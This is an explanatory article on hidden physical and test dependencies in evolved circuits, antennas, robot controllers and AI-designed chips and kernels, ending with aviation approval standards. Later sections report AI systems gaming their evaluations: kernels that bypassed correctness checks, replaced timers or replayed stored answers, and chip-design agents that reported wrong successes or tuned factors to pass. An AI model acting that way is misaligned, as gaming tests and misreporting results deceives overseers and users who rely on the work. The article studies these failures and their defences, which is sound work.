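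Aliasing happens when equipment samples a signal too rarely to follow it. Suppose a meter takes ten readings a second. An 11 Hz wave completes 1.1 cycles between readings, and a 1 Hz wave completes 0.1. Both are at the same point in their cycle at every reading, so the two waves give the same readings, and a search for a 1 Hz oscillator could select the 11 Hz one. Its apparent success depends on the sampling rate, because at 15 readings a second the 11 Hz wave would look like a 4 Hz wave.

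Repeating the test with the same equipment would reproduce the error, but a fast enough oscilloscope would show the true frequency. Layzell had prevented this error by measuring frequency with a separate hardware converter. His experiment was protected against both aliasing and mains hum, but it still produced radios.

In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman describe one of the Bell Labs circuits in more detail. Its output was a saw-tooth wave with random spikes, although a digital chip normally produces square waves, and its frequency changed slightly on another chip. The Bell Labs oscillators were sensitive to temperature too. The researchers found that running the transistors below their specified voltage often gave more and better solutions, so anyone who reused such a circuit would need to know the voltage at which it evolved.

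Experiments by Whitley and colleagues on modern Lattice chips help to separate the effects of evolution from ordinary differences between chips. The researchers ran a hand-designed oscillator, a simple chain of 96 logic blocks, on four chips. Its frequency spread of nearly 6% gives a rough baseline for manufacturing variation, because no search had adapted the design to any of those chips. The evolved oscillator's failures on other chips went far beyond this baseline. Only one copy produced any output, and it ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz.

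Even on its original chip, the evolved oscillator met its frequency target only loosely. The fitness function counted how often the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, without checking whether the pulses were evenly spaced. The best circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and each recovery counted as a pulse. In repeated measurements, the frequency missed the target by up to 100 Hz. As with the radios, an oscilloscope showed the irregularity immediately.

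The circuit clearly failed when heated to 62 °C, but its response to cold was easier to miss. In a refrigerator at 7 °C, it took several minutes to produce its normal output because the chip first had to warm up to near its usual operating temperature. A test that began with a warm chip would not reveal this delay. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a harder task on the same chip family, the evolution of a tone discriminator.

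### Four kinds of physical dependency

These cases fall into four groups, according to what a tester would have to change to expose the dependency.

| What the design depends on | Examples | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring equipment | The oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts; the sampling rate at Bell Labs | Use a different instrument or sampling rate, or disconnect the instrument |
| Surroundings | Radio signals from PCs; a faulty power wire; temperature | Move, shield, heat or cool the circuit, and vary its power supply |
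| History | The order in which the computer set the switches | Load the design in another order, and interrupt and restart it |
| Individual components | Particular transistors or chips | Run the unchanged design on several nominally identical units |

Passing one kind of test is no evidence that a design will pass the others. The NOT gate, for example, worked with new transistors but failed without the oscilloscope. Different kinds of dependency can also interact. Disconnecting the soldering iron, which was part of the surroundings, stopped the oscillators because their working state depended on how the computer had loaded them.

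Moving a design to another laboratory can change the equipment, the surroundings and the components at once. This makes a hidden dependency more likely to show up, but harder to identify. Whitley and colleagues changed only the chip and still could not explain why their evolved oscillator was silent on two of the three other chips.

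## Evolved designs made to work outside the laboratory

Testing a finished circuit on another chip exposes a dependency only after the search has built it in. Engineers can instead vary the conditions during the search, so that circuits that rely on a particular condition score worse than those that don't. Adrian Thompson tried this on the tone discriminator soon after documenting its weaknesses.

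### Several chips at once

Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, defined an operating envelope from seven conditions known to affect the old circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in fabrication, the chip's packaging, the electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He built a test rig, the Evolvatron, which scored every candidate on five different FPGAs held at the limits of that envelope. He evolved the final population of the 1996 experiment further instead of starting again from random strings.

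Some robustness evolved in four of five cases, but nothing guaranteed that it would extend to every condition inside the envelope. Testing at the limits makes sense if performance changes steadily between them, as the tone discriminator's flickering band did with temperature. But even if each of the seven conditions had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can test only five at a time.

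Thompson told Davidson in 1997 that evolution might produce a set of subcircuits, each for a different range of temperature. If that failed, he said, he would supply a clock without specifying how the circuit should use it. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) supplied a 6 MHz clock that the search could use or ignore.

Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of student slides from the University of São Paulo, summarise the procedure. The search kept one circuit at a time instead of 50. At each step it made three random changes to the switches that configure the cells, and tested the result on four FPGAs simultaneously. If the score fell, it undid the changes. On chip *n*, the score was

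*E*ₙ = (1 / 2*T*) × | (sum of *i*ₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − (sum of *i*ₜ over the 10 kHz tones) | − *P*ₙ,

where *T* is the number of tones and *i*ₜ is again the integrator's reading for tone *t*. The penalty *P*ₙ grew with every change of the output during a tone beyond the first. One change was free, since the output has to switch when a new tone arrives. The 1996 formula had no such penalty, and a brief wrong pulse hardly alters an average voltage.

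The fitness of the circuit was the lowest of the four scores:

*F* = min(*E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃, *E*₄).

A circuit that worked perfectly on three chips and badly on the fourth got the bad score, whereas averaging would have let the three good scores partly offset the bad one.

Silva and Floriano report that the resulting circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature. It also used the clock. When Thompson and Layzell put the design into a digital simulator, it behaved exactly as it did on the chips, whereas the 1996 circuit had never worked in simulation. The simulation result is better evidence of portability than success on a fifth chip would have been. A digital simulator models logic and delays but none of the quirks of an individual chip, so a circuit that works there cannot depend on them.

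The new circuit still looked odd because its simulated signals were full of brief transients. This led Thompson to suggest that evolution can find circuits that obey the rules of digital logic but are unlike those people look for. The circuit also still depended on the 6 MHz signal, but a manufacturer can list a clock frequency on a data sheet, which nobody could do for the unidentified timer in the original.

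Engineers can also manage a circuit's dependence on temperature instead of removing it. NASA Tech Briefs describes an AND gate that was evolved for 27 °C and malfunctioned as it was heated towards 180 °C, so the engineers evolved another gate for 180 °C. They planned to use several circuits, each covering a small part of the temperature range. Such a system needs a reliable mechanism for measuring the temperature and switching circuits, and that mechanism also becomes safety-critical.

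### From simulation to silicon at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

Unlike an FPGA, a custom chip cannot be reconfigured if the design works poorly. Stoica and colleagues wrote in 2004 that nobody had fabricated a custom chip with an evolved circuit layout, perhaps because nobody trusted the designs enough to pay for it. They found that the usual tests for logic gates were not sufficient for evolved ones.

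One of their OR gates had a hidden dependency on the order of its test inputs. The search had tested all four combinations of the gate's two inputs, in a single order that began with both at 0, and the gate gave the right output each time. But an OR gate outputs 0 for the first combination and 1 for the other three, so in that order its output rises once and never falls. When the group later tried every transition, the output took far too long to fall. The remedy was to test with a sequence of seven input settings that included all the relevant transitions, which made the simulation longer.

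The NAND gate that worked only with fast inputs needed a different fix. The group extended the simulated test to 1.5 seconds, long enough for a circuit that relied on stored charge to fail. They also kept the time steps short enough to measure the gate's speed, because slow tests alone produced slow gates.

With these additions, the group evolved a gate that computes NAND or NOR depending on whether its supply voltage is 1.8 or 3.3 volts. No conventional design existed for this, and the evolved gate was more compact than a NAND gate and a NOR gate combined with a selector. The group kept its restriction on where inputs may connect during the search, and afterwards ran the slower check of loading the gate with a copy of itself.

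The search used a simplified transistor model to save time. The group then checked the winning design against the manufacturer's detailed model, and found that it also worked with the parameters of another fabrication process. Finally, they had it made, and the measured waveforms agreed very well with the simulation for all input sequences. The gate had evolved for signals at 1 kHz, but it could run at 1 MHz with a lighter load.

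The search kept temperature and supply voltage at their nominal values, yet the gate, like most of the group's others, passed later temperature and voltage tests. The extra evaluations therefore cannot explain that part of its robustness. This was also one small gate on a prototype chip, and Stoica and colleagues warn that the simplified model would not be good enough for circuits at the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies.

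### What a simulated design can depend on

A design scored only in simulation cannot use physics that the simulator leaves out, because effects that are not calculated cannot change the score. No circuit evolved in a logic simulator could have become a radio receiver. But a simulated design can exploit the simulator's errors, as Feldt's braking programs did. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, but some could not be built because SPICE allowed them to use extremely high currents. The simulated temperature was also fixed at 27 °C, so selection did not favour circuits that also worked at 20 °C or 35 °C.

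Engineers can sometimes prevent a hidden dependency by restricting which designs can evolve. A group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, evolved circuits in a logic simulator because the real chip wore out after about 10,000 reprogrammings. Gate delays in a simulator don't exactly match those in a real chip, so the group banned feedback loops. Without feedback loops, a circuit's final output does not depend on gate delays.

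JPL's more general solution was *mixtrinsic* evolution, which combines extrinsic and intrinsic scoring. In one version, every candidate runs both in a simulator and on a chip. Another version needs fewer tests because it assigns each candidate to one or the other at random, and its descendants are tested on both over the generations. A design that relies on a simulator error or a quirk of the chip will eventually score badly, because the other test doesn't share it. The group later applied the same idea to two simulators with different levels of detail. This needs no hardware, but it doesn't catch designs that rely on an error both simulators share.

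### The antenna on Space Technology 5

The best-known evolved design used outside the laboratory is an antenna made of bent wire. NASA's three small Space Technology 5 (ST5) satellites, launched on 22 March 2006, carried it for communicating with the ground. Hornby, Globus and colleagues, who designed it, describe the work in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006).

The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across. At angles between 40° and 80° from straight up, its signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in every direction. It could reflect only a limited amount of the signal back into the transmitter.

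According to NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings and fitness functions. One encoded the antenna as a list of numbers, and the other as a small program of building instructions, such as "extend the wire by this length" and "turn by this angle". A standard program then calculated the radio field around each candidate's wires.

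Modelling the satellite's body took too long, so during the search the team simulated antennas on an infinite metal plate instead, knowing this was a large inaccuracy. An antenna could in principle have come to rely on the plate having no edges, so the team re-simulated promising designs on a plate the size and shape of the top of the satellite before building any.

The other obvious risk was imprecise manufacture, since nobody can bend a wire to exactly the angles in a computer file. The search scored each design several times, with small random changes to its angles and wire thickness, and used the worst score. A design that worked only with perfect geometry therefore had no advantage. Hornby and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies, so varying the geometry had given some protection against changes in frequency too.

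The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. While these were going through flight-qualification testing, the mission requirements changed because the satellites were going to a lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a usable signal closer to straight up, a region the first requirements had not covered. Both antennas had been selected for the original orbit, and this dependency was openly stated, so it was immediately clear that the old evidence no longer applied. The team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness function, and had a new design within about a month.

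In ground measurements, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of conventional helical antennas that a contractor had designed for the mission. That comparison concerns performance, while the case for safety rested on building the antenna, measuring it and putting it through the same kind of qualification as any other flight hardware.

An antenna is also an unusually favourable case. The physics of radio waves around a metal wire is well known and computers can calculate it accurately, copies of a wire differ little, and the finished part has no internal state that could depend on how it was switched on. The ST5 antenna's success is therefore weak evidence about evolved circuits, and weaker still about evolved software.

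### Randomly varying what must not matter

The Evolvatron and the antenna both follow the principle behind Jakobi's remedy for simulated robots, which is to randomly vary whatever the design must not rely on. Jakobi varied the implementation aspects, which exist only in the simulator, and also features that correspond to something real, such as a sensor's response. The latter should vary only a little, because the robot needs them but the simulator never reproduces them exactly.

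Choosing the size of these small changes requires measuring how wrong the simulator is. In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (2020), Garvie, Flascher and colleagues measured how a small wheeled robot with a poor camera responded to motor commands, and how its infrared sensors responded to plain wood at many angles and distances. They then added random noise at the measured level to the simulation. The controllers were real transistor circuits on a programmable chip, connected to the simulated robot during evolution. They transferred to the physical robot without loss of performance.

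The circuits ran on a real chip throughout, so noise in the simulator could not stop them from relying on the transistors they used. In separate experiments, Garvie and colleagues evolved circuits that had to work in several areas of the chip. This removes dependence on one group of transistors, but all the areas still share a chip, a power supply and a temperature.

Researchers who train neural networks for robots call the same idea *domain randomisation*. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, because the training textures varied so much that real ones were just another variation.

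OpenAI (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of how much to vary the simulated conditions. Whenever the simulated hand coped with the current range of conditions, such as cube size or finger friction, the program widened the range. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts at moderately difficult scrambles and 20% of attempts at the hardest. It also kept working, to some extent, when the researchers put a rubber glove on it or tied two of its fingers together, neither of which had occurred in training.

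Domain randomisation is now routine for walking robots. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained controllers for two models of humanoid robot in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, while varying the robot's dynamics, roughening the ground and pushing the robot. Randomisation can work less well for more athletic movements. He, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, argue that it tends to produce overly cautious controllers, because one controller has to suit every simulated body. They instead recorded how a real humanoid's movements differed from the simulation, trained a model to correct the difference, and continued training the controller in the corrected simulator. The robot followed the intended movements more closely than it did with domain randomisation.

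ASAP's gain comes from tuning a controller to measurements from one robot, which also gives the controller more opportunity to depend on that robot, much as the tone discriminator depended on its chip.

Even when a condition is varied during evolution, the resulting design can fail to cope with it. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, scoring candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs. The circuits did not work on the rest. Drawing a new random set of inputs every generation also produced no circuit that worked in general, although Jakobi's reasoning suggests it should have helped. One explanation is that circuits were scored only on the current inputs and got no credit for handling earlier ones.

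The more serious limit is that somebody has to think of a condition before testing for it. The glove and the antenna's wider frequency range show that varying the conditions sometimes protects against more than the designers listed, but nobody can count on this. Thompson could list seven conditions because he had already studied how a circuit failed. The JPL group added the order of the inputs to its tests only after an OR gate had failed, although its engineers knew how logic gates are used.

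## Machine-designed chips and machine-optimised code in current use

The search that produced the tone discriminator wrote configuration bits directly into a chip and scored the chip's output voltage. Systems that design digital chips today work further from the physics, by writing *register-transfer level* (RTL) code. This code, in a language such as Verilog, describes the registers that store a circuit's bits and the logic that updates them at each clock tick. Other software turns the code into gates and wires. RTL code cannot specify a stray capacitance, whether a person or a machine writes it.

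### How digital design rules shut out stray physics

In a *synchronous* circuit, every feedback loop passes through a register, and registers take in new values only when the clock ticks. Between ticks a signal may flicker or overshoot, provided it settles in time. Two conditions must hold on every path from one register to the next:

*d*ₘₐₓ + *s* ≤ *T* and *d*ₘᵢₙ ≥ *h*.

Here *T* is the time between ticks, and *d*ₘₐₓ and *d*ₘᵢₙ are the longest and shortest times a signal can take along the path. The signal must be steady for a time *s* before the tick and a time *h* after it.

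*Static timing analysis* adds up the delays on every path and checks both conditions. It uses no test inputs, so it checks a path that matters once a year as thoroughly as one in frequent use. Engineers repeat the analysis at *corners*, the extreme combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. A path that takes 700 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) on a typical chip might take 950 on a slow, hot chip with a low supply voltage. If *s* is 40, that path just fits a clock period of 1,000. On fast, cold chips with a high supply voltage, the second condition may fail because a new signal may arrive before the register has safely stored the old one.

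The tone discriminator would fail before this arithmetic began because its loops contain no registers. Obeying the rules also takes up space on the chip. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small processor that AI agents designed and submitted for manufacture under one researcher's direction. Of the processor's 11,212 logic cells, 1,267 serve only to delay signals that would otherwise arrive too early.

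In return, the design becomes portable. In 2026 Kai-Chieh Hsu used an agent to design a small processor for a 130-nanometre manufacturing process at 100 MHz, then moved the same RTL to a computer model of a 7-nanometre process, where it met its timing requirements at the first attempt, at about 1.5 GHz. Neither result comes from a finished chip, but the evolved oscillator, by contrast, produced no output on two chips of its own chip model.

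To check a circuit's logic, which timing analysis does not cover, engineers can use *formal equivalence checking* to compare it with a trusted circuit. The software connects both circuits to the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with a gate that outputs 1 if they differ. A solver then searches for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits agree on every input, including those that engineers did not test.

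### AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm that uses language models to generate variations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the Verilog of an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip. The rewrite removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google put the new version into an upcoming TPU.

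Suppose a circuit adds two 32-bit numbers and stores the sum in 34 bits. The largest possible sum needs only 33, so the top bit is always 0 and a search can safely remove it. If the test data contained no large numbers, the 33rd bit would also be 0 in every test, and a search that relied on those tests could remove it too. The circuit would then depend on its inputs being small, a condition nobody had specified. Testing every pair of inputs at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but an equivalence check could quickly find a pair for which the old and new circuits give different results.

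Google DeepMind says the proposal had to pass "robust verification methods" that confirmed the circuit still worked correctly. It does not name the methods, though equivalence checking is the standard choice for such a rewrite. The achievement was modest, because the software that turns Verilog into gates independently found the same saving.

By 2026, Google regularly used AlphaEvolve in TPU design. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. An equivalence checker can verify a circuit's logic even if nobody understands it, so counterintuitive logic is much easier to approve than a design that relies on counterintuitive physics.

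### What the newest design agents still get wrong

Equivalence checking needs a trusted circuit to compare against, and a new design often has none. Developers then rely on tests, which can miss problems.

*ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose RTL and a fixed program accepts a change only if the test results strictly improve. The system solved 89 of 92 tasks in one part of a standard benchmark. The researchers then rechecked 448 designs that had passed the official tests. They compared designs with reference circuits where these existed, reran the tests with new random inputs, and found that 31 designs (7%) were functionally wrong. The true number may be higher, since they had references for only 216 designs. New tests built from the failures caught 22 of the 31.

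ChipArc also optimised a small arithmetic accelerator, cutting its area by 68% and its energy use by 83% compared with the AI-written starting design. A bounded formal check, which covers every input sequence up to a set number of clock ticks, found a communication fault that the ordinary tests and 24 further tests had missed.

Independent checking also lowers the apparent success rate of other agents. *AIChipBench* (2026) freezes each agent's final design and sends it to an isolated evaluator. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, scored about 25 out of 100. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) reports 396 attempts by six agents to turn a specification into a physical layout. Only 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue ones qualified. Most of these failures are ordinary bad engineering, and they do no harm if the design is rejected. The 31 faulty designs that passed their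 official tests are closer to hidden dependencies, because each worked only on the inputs in those tests.

Performance figures can also depend on the tests. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a processor called Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler design in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the ratio was 3.83. The lead is still large, but a buyer who runs untuned programs should expect the lower figure.

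### Analogue blocks, where the wiring matters again

Analogue circuits work with continuous voltages, so small electrical effects between clock ticks affect them. Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, gave general-purpose AI agents written specifications for several analogue blocks, including a converter that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number. The agents produced complete layouts that met their targets in simulation.

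The converter's signal quality was 8 to 13 decibels (dB) lower when simulations first included the resistance and capacitance of the wires than when they used the circuit diagram alone. In one layout, wires coupled to the capacitors that set the converter's accuracy, a mistake that an agent from another company later repeated. In another layout, an imbalance of half a femtofarad, far too small to appear in the diagram, shifted the converter's decision threshold by up to 35 millivolts.

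The agents sometimes reported successful results that proved wrong when checked. One reported ratio of signal to noise and distortion, 66.99 dB, was too high because the software treated capacitance between two wires as capacitance to ground. The correct figure was 57.67 dB, which means over eight times as much noise and distortion relative to the signal. In another case, an agent used the output to choose correction factors that made it pass, although a real chip could not obtain those factors without calibration. Yoshioka caught both errors because a separate program recalculated the results, and calls agents "completely blind to everything those checks omit".

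His own checks are also incomplete. Three of the four blocks have final results only for typical transistors at 27 °C, and none of the simulations covered random mismatch between neighbouring transistors.

### Radio parts designed by neural networks

The shape of the metal in a radio-frequency filter determines how it filters, because the filtering comes from coupling between neighbouring strips. Digital designers suppress this coupling. Engineers traditionally design these filters by starting from a known shape, such as a comb or a hairpin, and adjusting its dimensions.

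Neural design replaces the known shapes with patterns of metal on a surface divided into pixels. Researchers simulate many of these patterns to train a network that predicts how each one will pass or reflect signals at each frequency. A search or a second network then proposes patterns that fit the target, and the first network scores them in a fraction of the time a full simulation would take. A Princeton University group published a general version for radio chips in 2024. *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on a later design system, cites the group's amplifiers, including one whose maximum output power stays within 3 dB of its peak from 30 to 94 GHz. Designers of photonic parts, which guide light, use similar methods.

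Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, design 8 mm square boards with 64 by 64 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be metal or bare, one layer would have about 10¹²³³ possible patterns. The predicted behaviour of their designs differed from the target by 0.77 dB on average, with a standard deviation of 1.28 dB.

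That figure compares one network's prediction with the request and includes no measurement of a finished part. It may also be optimistic, because a search can exploit a predictor's errors just as it can a simulator's. A full simulation of the selected design can catch such errors, and measuring a finished part can reveal effects that the simulation omits.

Dreossi and colleagues built two filters to validate the method. One replaced a hairpin filter whose gaps were too narrow for the manufacturing rules. Minimum-gap rules give some protection against variation, because an error of 0.02 mm changes a 0.1 mm gap by 20% but a 0.4 mm gap by only 5%. Photonic designers often also score each shape as it would look after slightly too much or too little etching. Two successful filters show that the designs can work when built, but they are too few to show how much copies would vary in production.

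Even if a filter matches the target at its terminals, an auditor still doesn't know where the energy goes inside its unfamiliar shape. *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) combines neural design with measurements of the electric field around the part. Mapping the field could show an auditor whether a filter couples to something beyond its edges, such as a metal case missing from the simulation.

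### Neural networks trained on the device itself

The closest modern counterpart to intrinsic evolution is an analogue chip that is trained in place. The chip stores each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny component, which sets how much current flows for a given voltage. Input voltages drive the rows of a grid of these components, and the currents add up along the columns, so the circuit multiplies the inputs by the weights and sums the results. No two components are exactly alike, and training on the chip can adapt to their differences.

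Training a neural network directly on a chip clearly helps it perform on that chip. *Adaptive Learning Rule for Hardware-based Deep Neural Networks Using Electronic Synapse Devices* (2017) found that increasing variation between components significantly reduced accuracy when researchers calculated the weights elsewhere and copied them in, but that training on the chip removed the loss. In *In-situ Stochastic Training of MTJ Crossbar based Neural Networks* (2018), 20% variation raised the error rate by no more than 2% in networks trained on the chip.

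Moving the learned weights is another matter. In a simple model, the weight that a component delivers is

*w* + *m* + *e*,

where *w* is the setting, *m* is a permanent quirk of that component and *e* is a random error that changes every time someone programs it. Training on chip 1 can choose *w* to cancel *m*₁. On chip 2, the remaining error is then *m*₂ − *m*₁. If the quirks are independent and equally large on both chips, this difference is typically √2, or about 1.4, times as large as *m*₂ alone, which is the error that weights calculated for an ideal chip would suffer. By this reasoning, training that adapts perfectly to one chip makes the weights less portable than ignoring the chip altogether.

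The random error *e* has the opposite effect. It differs each time, so training can't cancel it and instead favours networks that tolerate it, as Jakobi's random variation did for robots. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports results that fit this pattern. In a simulated move to a new chip, networks trained with the chip in the loop lost almost no accuracy in two cases and under 2% in a third, while networks trained in ordinary software lost far more. But the simulation added errors in programming the weights, which correspond to *e*, so it is weaker evidence that the networks would tolerate permanent differences between chips.

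*Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023) found that error rose slowly until variation reached about 70% of the level assumed for the device, and much faster beyond that. Retraining every chip would solve the problem, but each unit would then carry a slightly different design, as happened when Thompson re-evolved his circuit for new silicon. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) instead draws new random component errors throughout training in software. This takes longer, but is meant to produce one set of weights that still works when transferred to real hardware.

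### Program code that passed by exploiting its test

Machine-optimised code can depend on the machine it runs on and the program that tests it. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics processor. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim of a 10- to 100-fold speed-up over ordinary code.

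Outsiders ran the kernels within days. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results", which should have been a warning. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader, @main_horse, with discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. A memory flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company apologised, strengthened its tests and began revising its results.

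*Kevin* (2025) describes a memory flaw of this sort in KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks. The test program ran a trusted version first, leaving the right answer in memory, and then gave the same memory to the kernel under test. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would pass because the rest was already there. The result depended on what had run before, as the behaviour of Layzell's oscillators depended on the order in which the computer set the switches. The fix was to run the kernel under test first.

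Sakana's researchers later published a stricter benchmark. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), excluding the flawed tasks cut the overall speed-up across 200 KernelBench tasks from 3.13 to 1.49 times. The work also found kernels that gave correct results for the array sizes tested but wrong results, with no error message, for others.

The problem persists with stronger language models. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploiting the test. It detected the exploits with runtime checks and a language model that read the code. The four most common exploits are listed below.

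| What the kernel did | Share of all submissions | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than required | 6.4% | Inputs that need the full precision or range |
| Replaced the function that measures time | 3.3% | A clock the kernel cannot alter |
| Did its work in a queue that the timer ignored | 2.5% | Waiting for every queue to finish |
| Stored the right answer and replayed it | 1.6% | New inputs during the timed runs |

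The first exploit could do the most harm outside the benchmark. A common 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504, so a kernel that uses it may work for years and then fail on an unusually large value. The other three mostly make a kernel look faster than it is, although replaying a stored answer can also give wrong results when the input changes. *CUDA-L1* (2025) had already described the timer exploit and proposed waiting for all the queues to finish. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes such defences in its specification and gives credit for speed only when it can trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

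A kernel can also depend on the installed software. The startup Wafer found one that requested more fast on-chip memory than the processor had and read whatever lay past the end. The kernel ran under version 6.4 of ROCm, the software layer for AMD's graphics processors, but version 7 rejects such requests. Wafer now runs each kernel repeatedly and requires bit-for-bit identical output.

Limiting what a search may change is often safer than trying to catch every exploit. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, but it could change only how the kernel divided a large multiplication into smaller ones. A poor choice would slow the kernel without changing the mathematical operation. Google also tested the result on array sizes that the search had not used.

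### Which channels remain open

In digital logic, synchronous design rules and timing analysis prevent most of the physical dependencies that the Sussex circuits exploited. Equivalence checking rules out hidden logical dependencies wherever a trusted reference exists. Without a reference, a design can still be correct only for the inputs used in its tests. The physical safeguards also rely on accurate delay figures for the cells, which come from measurement and modelling. Hickey's agents proved much of their design correct by machine, but the proof does not cover semiconductor physics.

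Analogue and radio parts have no comparable barrier, because coupling and component values are part of how they work. Manufacturing rules exclude the most fragile shapes, and simulations at several corners expose some dependencies on temperature and process. Effects that the simulator omits remain unchecked until someone measures several finished parts. Chips that learn in place are even more exposed, because their training is meant to adapt to one device's quirks. Optimised code falls between these cases, because an equivalence proof can cover its results but its speed always depends on a particular processor and its software.

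Using a rule to close a channel also means trusting the software that enforces the rule. Three different agents built the three checkers for Hickey's hardware, and the checkers disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. Aviation authorities address this risk through *tool qualification*, which requires evidence that a tool is reliable when nobody fully checks its output by other means.

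## Approval of aircraft electronics and software

Tool qualification is part of the process by which aviation authorities approve electronics and software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can't test equipment under every condition it will meet, so they also want evidence of how its maker designed and checked it. The amount of evidence depends on the *development assurance level* (DAL), which ranges from A, for functions whose failure could cause a crash, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety.

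Four standards describe most of the work of approving aircraft electronics and software. Industry committees publish each one under a DO number in the United States and an ED number in Europe.

| Standard | Subject | US edition | Where the authorities recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-254 / ED-80 | Electronic hardware | April 2000 | FAA AC 20-152A, EASA AMC 20-152A |
| DO-178C / ED-12C | Software | December 2011 | FAA AC 20-115D, EASA AMC 20-115D |
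| DO-330 / ED-215 | Tools used to design or check the product | December 2011 | FAA AC 20-115D, EASA AMC 20-115D |
| DO-160G / ED-14G | Environmental tests of finished equipment | December 2010 | FAA AC 21-16G, EASA CS-ETSO |

EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) accepts ED-80 as one way to comply with the agency's regulations, but these standards are not themselves laws. A manufacturer may propose another way if it is equally safe and EASA approves it. The regulations therefore don't ban evolved circuits as such, but someone has to justify using one.

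### What the hardware standard asks for

DO-254 is more than 25 years old, and the authorities have added their own objectives. The FAA's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) contains objectives for custom chips, including FPGAs, at levels A to C. The manufacturer first writes down what the chip must do and checks that these requirements are correct and complete. At levels A and B, the check must be independent.

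Engineers then turn the requirements into a detailed design, usually in a language such as Verilog. The design must follow the company's written design standards. At levels A and B, engineers must also trace the design back to the requirements, which makes a circuit element with no stated purpose harder to miss. After software converts the code into a physical layout, engineers review the software's reports for signs that it ran incorrectly.

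The tests must cover every requirement. The FAA recommends physical tests in the environment where the chip will work, but it accepts simulation of the finished layout for features that engineers can't reach from the chip's pins. Engineers must also verify the chip's timing across variations in temperature, supply voltage and fabrication, using the chip manufacturer's figures. Static timing analysis is one accepted method.

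For levels A and B, the company must also write requirements for abnormal and boundary conditions, including what the chip should do in them, and do extra analysis, such as checking whether its tests have exercised every element of the design. The FAA warns that this check does not show whether the tests are complete. A test suite can exercise every line of a design without varying a hidden condition that the design depends on.

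### Software and structural coverage

DO-178C follows the same pattern for software. Engineers write requirements, trace the code to them and derive tests from them. They then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests exercised.

Suppose a program sounds an alarm if an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, so the alarm must sound in one test and stay silent in another. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests can do this for the alarm: low with the wheels up, high with the wheels up, and low with the wheels down. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

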